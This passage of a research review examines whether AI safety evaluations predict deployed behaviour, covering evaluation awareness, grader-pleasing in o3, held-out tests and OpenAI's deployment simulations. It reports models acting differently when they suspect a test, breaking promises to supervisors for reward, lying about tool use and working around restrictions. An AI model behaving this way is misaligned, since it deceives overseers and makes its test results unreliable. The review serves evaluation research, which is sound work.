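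Metagaming does not always lead to good behaviour. On a test about seeking power, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight during capability training, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. Metagaming also seems rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's coding conversations and about 0.03% of the replies in a sample from ChatGPT. If recognising a test makes models behave better, and they seldom suspect one in ordinary use, tests will tend to overstate how well they normally behave.

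### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Other research gives conflicting answers. A study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that stated awareness makes models look safer than they are, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that Knecht and colleagues found small effects at most when they inserted and removed such statements in a range of openly available reasoning models. It also cites work in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifted its behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. The effect is probably real for some models on some tests, but it varies too much to assume a standard correction.

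Measuring awareness is also difficult. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a simple detector applied to the internal activity of six open models could tell test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance in every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the detector barely predicted which answers did show it. The detector may have been responding partly to the style of test questions rather than to the model's recognition that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that six ways of measuring awareness in open models hardly agreed with one another.

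How often a model mentions a test can even fall while its ability to recognise one improves. Joe O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites the UK institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for the previous model were 72% and 11%. (The 80% would mean more alongside the rate at which the model mistakes real use for a test, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would score 100%.)

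A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always make the results misleading. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the task itself makes a model suspect a test, the same task should raise the same suspicion in real use, so the results would still be representative. Awareness is a problem when the test contains clues that real use lacks.

It also matters why a model responds to those clues. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to the features of tests from one that uses those features to pursue different aims in different situations. A developer can't tell which kind a model is from its behaviour in the test. More varied training might fix overfitting, but a model of the second kind might learn to recognise the new tests too. The results of Dubiński and colleagues look like overfitting,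 but the results of the anti-scheming training are harder to classify.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* argues for a third possibility, that some models misbehave in tests because they are acting the way they think researchers want them to. It found that models still suspected a test after researchers told them they were in real use, and that training models to flatter people made them more sensitive to clues about testing. If this is right, some alignment tests exaggerate how badly models would behave in practice. Surrogates in medicine can also make a treatment look less effective than it is, as bacterial killing did for gamma-interferon.

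### Learning to please the grader

Much of the training that makes models more capable is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

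Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They made two copies of o3 from each of several points in its capability training, before any safety training, and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete a coding task by breaking that promise.

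| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and it also grew on a second test, about falsifying reports. In a larger set of experiments, the documents concerned trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The grader's supposed preferences gained influence during training, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed much less. That makes it unlikely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

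The capability training shows how a misleading score could arise, though it is not an exact parallel to CAST or torcetrapib because it was not an attempt to improve an alignment score. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that result would think the model fairly honest, but its honesty depended largely on its belief about the grader, and the researchers could reverse the behaviour by changing that belief.

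Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. The grader's influence on coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

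The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on false documents may also change a model in unintended ways. In the early version of o3, for example, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they discussed honesty so much. These versions also had not yet had safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that people used.

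### Keeping some measures out of training

These experiments found hidden misbehaviour with a test that the training had not targeted, which is the main argument for keeping some measures out of training altogether. In CAST, doctors had chosen each patient's treatment from heart-rhythm readings, so only a measure they had not used for that, the number of deaths, could reveal the harm.

Training on a test isn't always a mistake, because it may produce a better model. Suppose every aligned model passes a test. After a pass, the odds that the model is aligned are

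odds before the test ÷ share of misaligned models that pass

Training on the test can improve the odds beforehand, but it also helps misaligned models to pass. The figures below are invented:

| Use of the test | Models aligned before the test | Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept out of training | 50% | 10% | 91% |
| Used in training, which helps a little | 60% | 80% | 65% |
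| Used in training, which helps a lot | 95% | 80% | 96% |

Training on the test gives the best result in the last row and the worst in the middle row. The developer can't easily tell which has happened, because 92% of models pass in the middle row and 99% in the last. If the developer had kept a second test out of training, and it still caught 90% of misaligned models, 64% of models would pass it in the middle row and about 96% in the last. So it makes sense to train on some measures and keep others for checking the result.

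The reserved tests need to differ in kind from the ones used in training. More questions like the standard eight would not have exposed the models that Dubiński and colleagues studied, and more chats would not have exposed Anthropic's. A developer also may not know which contexts to test. Dubiński and colleagues could design their tests because they knew what the bad training data looked like, but a company with data from many sources usually won't know this.

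Keeping a test out of training also helps to limit evaluation awareness. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that models have become better at spotting tests partly because companies train them on tests, which teaches them what tests have in common. OpenAI warns of a similar problem in monitoring, where training a model directly against signs of metagaming might only make those signs harder to detect. While models still write their reasoning openly, OpenAI is instead using it to check whether new detection methods work.

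A reserved test can still be uninformative. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for satisfying simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. The models' scores on existing safety benchmarks mostly did not predict which ones would learn to exploit those users. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, which predicted the result well when models gave advice about harmful habits (a correlation of −0.87). Scores on a discrimination benchmark correlated with exploitation positively in one setting and negatively in another. With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 in either direction to stand out from chance, so the study could have missed moderately useful benchmarks.

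Reserved tests also become less informative with use. If a company uses one to choose between versions of a model, it may pick a version that scored well partly by luck, though this distorts the score much less than training on the test directly. The temptation to train on a test is greater once it finds a problem. Turning failures into new tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, is sensible, but once a company trains a model to pass such a test, it needs a new one to find out whether the repair worked.

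## Testing whether evaluation scores predict deployed behaviour

Even if developers keep a test out of training, its scores may not predict how a model behaves in use. To find out, they have to measure that behaviour and compare it with the scores. Companies that run AI products can do this for ordinary behaviour, because they change their products constantly and see within weeks how users fare. The statistical methods are the same ones medical researchers use to compare effects across trials.

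### Each product change as a trial

After changing a prompt or swapping one model for another, a company can score the old and new versions on a fixed set of tasks, which takes hours. It can also run an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a good score is enough to release a change without an A/B test. Every past change that went through both checks counts as one trial, and together these trials can show whether a change's effect on the score predicts its effect on users.

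Companies usually validate their evaluations by checking that an AI judge agrees with people about individual answers, or that a benchmark ranks models as people would. An evaluation can pass both checks even if changes that raise its score don't benefit users.

Schultzberg's main example is an invented customer-support agent. An AI judge scores whether its replies solve the customer's problem. The outcome is whether the problem stays solved for a week without help from a human. The company has a record of 200 past changes. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points on the score and 0.3 points on the share of problems solved. The true R² between the two sets of effects is 0.6.

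The company sees only estimates of these effects. The typical error is 1 point for the score and 0.3 points for the A/B test, so the share of the observed variation that is real is

4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 for the score, and 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for the outcome.

The R² in the company's records is therefore only about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, which makes the evaluation look much worse than it is. Companies know roughly how large these errors are, so they can correct for them and get an estimate close to 0.6.

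The corrected figures give a rule for the next change. If it raises the score by *x* points, the predicted gain in problems solved is

0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5)

percentage points, and the prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Suppose the company will accept a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help. The predicted gain must then be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.28 points, which requires a score gain of 2.94 points. This is the surrogate threshold effect that Burzykowski and Buyse proposed for drug trials. By the same reasoning, the company can drop any change that lowers the score by more than 3.02 points. Everything in between needs an A/B test.

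| True R² | Score gain needed to skip the A/B test | Changes released on the score alone | Changes dropped on the score alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% |

Even with an R² of 0.6, the company still has to run four fifths of its A/B tests. Halving the evaluation's error would help somewhat, lowering the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

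The rule needs data from many past changes. In simulations where its error rate was meant to stay within 5%, the rule exceeded that limit for one in five sets of 100 past changes, and for 6% of sets of 400. Few alignment researchers have measured both the score and the released model's behaviour for anywhere near 100 training methods.

The past changes also have to be of the same kind as the next one. Suppose small edits to a prompt barely affect the score or the outcome for users, while new models improve both a great deal. Across all the changes, the score and the outcome rise together, even if the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. Schultzberg constructs a case where the R² is 0 within each of two groups but 0.81 across both combined.

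### A judge that treats two versions differently

An AI judge's mistakes do little harm if it makes them equally often for both versions. In the support example, the judge normally passes 90% of correct replies and 5% of incorrect ones, so a real gain of 2 points is measured as 1.7. If every change shrinks by the same factor, the R² stays the same and the company only has to adjust the scale.

The result is much worse if the judge is slightly less likely to recognise a correct reply in the new version's style:

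| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies that are really correct | 63% | 65% |
| Correct replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Incorrect replies that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| Score | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A three-point difference in the judge's accuracy makes a real gain of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25. Adding more tasks would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. If the company knew only that the judge's accuracy could differ by up to three points in either direction, it could conclude only that the true effect was between a loss of 3.8 points and a gain of 3.2.

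AI judges tend to favour their own writing, and a new model writes in a new style, so a judge can be biased when it compares two versions of a model. People can correct this by grading a sample of replies from both versions. The problem also applies to alignment experiments, many of which rely on AI judges to compare a model before and after training.

### Headlines and bank customers

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that ran thousands of randomised tests of its headlines. An AI judge rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the R² was 0.023. To skip an A/B test, a change would have had to raise the score by 134 points on a scale that only goes up to 100, so the rule would have required a test for every change.

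Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise doesn't explain why the score predicted clicks so poorly. The judge was rating clarity, and clear headlines don't necessarily get more clicks. The Upworthy case is therefore a poor guide to how often sensible evaluations fail, but it does show the rule working as it should when a score is nearly useless.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from simulated conversations correlated strongly with results from real customers at the bank Nubank. The study covered support agents for five kinds of request. For questions about card delivery, the new agent raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 points and the share of requests handled without a human by 29 percentage points.

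So an evaluation can predict real outcomes when people design it around those outcomes and keep checking it against them. But these improvements were large, and a score that detects them may miss small ones. Customer satisfaction is also an imperfect outcome because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, a company can raise satisfaction with its AI agent by passing frustrated customers to humans.

### Why a rule that works can stop working unnoticed

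Once a company starts releasing the highest-scoring changes without A/B tests, it no longer learns how those changes affect users, which is the evidence that justified relying on scores. It still tests changes with middling scores, but if developers find ways to raise the score without helping anyone, the damage will be among the high-scoring changes it doesn't test.

Schultzberg simulated this. At first, higher scores meant better outcomes. Then the relationship changed, so that beyond a true gain of 2 points any further rise in the score made users worse off. The company considered 150 changes in each period and released about 19 of them on their scores:

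| | Before the relationship changed | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised share of harmful releases | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Actual share | about 6% | 31% |

Monitoring the remaining A/B tests was almost useless. It detected the problem in 1.7% of the simulations, less than its 4.7% false alarm rate before anything had gone wrong.

The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise release untested. The sample has to be random so that it represents the rest. When the company tested 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four periods, and went back to testing everything. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 per simulation to 23.

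Audits add only a modest burden, since the company can release an audited change to most users straight away and keep a small group on the old version. Audits serve the same purpose as confirmatory trials in medicine, but only a sample of releases needs them. The FDA has no equivalent audit for drugs approved on validated surrogates such as blood pressure.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

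OpenAI has tested whether it can forecast misbehaviour as well as customer satisfaction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
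3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. AI graders count how often each known kind occurs, and this rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders count how often it occurs in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. Because the prompts come from real users, they contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the standard evaluations.

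OpenAI's usual evaluation for forbidden content consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this evaluation with the simulation on rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual evaluation in 7 of 13 (54%). But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. The simulation's advantage was much smaller across all 27 cases, where it was right 20 times (74%) and the usual evaluation 16 times (59%).

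Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation can be high even if the forecasts are poor, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

In the formal comparison for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better where rates had moved by a factor of at least 1.5 (8 of 11) and worse where they had not (3 of 9). These are some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

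| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and no one could have derived it from the old rate. The forecast in the last row was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a large fall in a behaviour that tripled. OpenAI traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the software that serves users, which it has since fixed. But a developer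 who sees a reassuring forecast can't tell beforehand whether it contains an error like this.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance. The team registered a set before the release, but then improved the method and replaced them about six weeks later, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, it corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that the team biased the outcome in its favour.

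The simulation should be judged as a surrogate by comparing changes rather than levels. For each of the nine kinds of forbidden content, the published rates show the change from one model to the next, both in the simulation and in real use. The R² between the simulated and real changes, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.36. The true figure could well be higher, because some of the behaviours are so rare that their rates are mostly noise. But the 27 cases come from only three releases, and all nine rates in a release reflect the same new model. This is equivalent to three medical trials with nine outcomes each, and three trials are far too few to validate a surrogate.

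### Agents and public conversations

Simulation is harder when a model works as an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by its staff. An AI judge was then shown pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the imitating model had a copy of the original code and examples of real tool responses, and 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had neither.

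Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, which is useful for such old data. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent work than for the others.

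They also used the public conversations to rank models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong. For 11 of the models, Leike had published scores from automated audits, which look for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Sheahan and Carroll are cautious about this apparently strong support for the audits. They suggest that both measures may mostly reflect how good a model is in general. Schultzberg's warning about combining different kinds of changes is another reason for caution. Newer models are better at most things, so almost any two measures of quality will agree across several generations. That agreement doesn't show that we can use an audit to tell which of two training methods makes the same model safer.

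### Learning from failures in use

Tests can miss problems when they don't resemble the new use. OpenAI's existing tests covered shorter tasks, and its long-running model sometimes worked around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, which short tests could hardly have revealed. Training the model to remember instructions kept it well behaved for longer.

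OpenAI also reports that when it improved the model's results on tests built from the failures, the model behaved more safely in real use. Alignment researchers need to establish this kind of link between score and outcome. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it added monitoring and gave users more control over the sessions at the same time as it retrained the model. There was no comparison group without the new training, so the better test results may explain only part of the improvement in use.

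OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the known failures, but a few weeks of limited use by staff can't show whether the new tests would predict the next kind of failure.

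### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The report gives three reasons for the gap. Many tests don't measure what they are meant to measure, even accurate scores may not predict behaviour in use, and no one can think of every way a model might fail.

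Researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so the benchmarks missed this effect much as a surrogate endpoint can miss a drug's side effect.

Medical chatbots provide one of the few measurements of the gap from a randomised trial. Language models identified the right condition 95% of the time when they received a complete description written by doctors. When members of the public used the same models for help, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* divides the fall into steps:

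| What the test includes | Correct condition |
| --- | --- |
| A complete description written by doctors | 95% |
| A single message written by a patient | 83% |
| A full conversation with a patient | 64% |
| Real users, who decide for themselves | 34% |

Better tests could reveal about half of the gap, since developers can collect patients' messages and conversations. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which no test of the model alone can measure. The size of each step depends partly on the order in which researchers make the changes. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most safety assessments examine a model in isolation, and few involve representative groups of people.

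The format of a question can change a model's safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran about 60,000 tests on six leading models. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed the scores by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a program scores the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge grades the open-ended ones. A developer could therefore make the same model look considerably safer just by changing the format.

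Gringras found that some changes in test format shift different models' scores in opposite directions. This could distort comparisons between training methods, whereas a shift that affected every model equally would matter little. One experiment used software that splits a question into parts, gives them to copies of the model, and combines the answers. On a test of flattery, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Two other ways of setting up the models changed the average safety score by less than 2 points, so the problem isn't universal. The study didn't compare any of these scores with behaviour in real use, so it can't show which format predicts that behaviour better.

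### Rare, severe and later behaviour

The best of this evidence concerns ordinary misbehaviour in models similar to their predecessors, measured within weeks of release. Developers can forecast some of that behaviour reasonably well, and they soon learn where they were wrong. Forecasts of rare failures are much weaker. OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

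Finding new kinds of misbehaviour is harder still. The audit of 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none, but it was designed to rule out only those that occur more often than about 1 in 35,000, assuming it detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. Such an audit would have caught the calculator behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, which is encouraging, but this is only one example and the behaviour was fairly common.

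Developers could look for rare failures by deliberately sampling risky conversations and then adjusting for how uncommon they are. This works only if past conversations contain the situations that matter, and a model with a new ability or access to a new system will meet situations that no earlier user created. OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so they could miss these if the reasoning stopped showing them.

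Comparing forecast and observed failures per 100,000 replies suits common, limited harms that a developer can correct after release. If a failure is so severe that the developer can't undo it, the comparison comes too late to prevent the harm.

Schultzberg's rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which he calls the strongest assumption in his paper. This is plausible for another edit to a support agent's prompt, but much less so for a model that can do things no earlier model could, just as a record built on statins is weak evidence about a drug with a new mechanism.

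Developers could test part of this assumption with models they already have. They could apply several dozen training methods to an old, weak model and record how much each improves its scores. They could then apply the same methods to a much stronger model and measure how it behaves in limited use. If the methods that raised the weak model's scores most also improved the stronger model's behaviour most, that would be evidence that score gains in one generation of models predict better behaviour in the next. The stronger model would still be one that people can supervise and withdraw.
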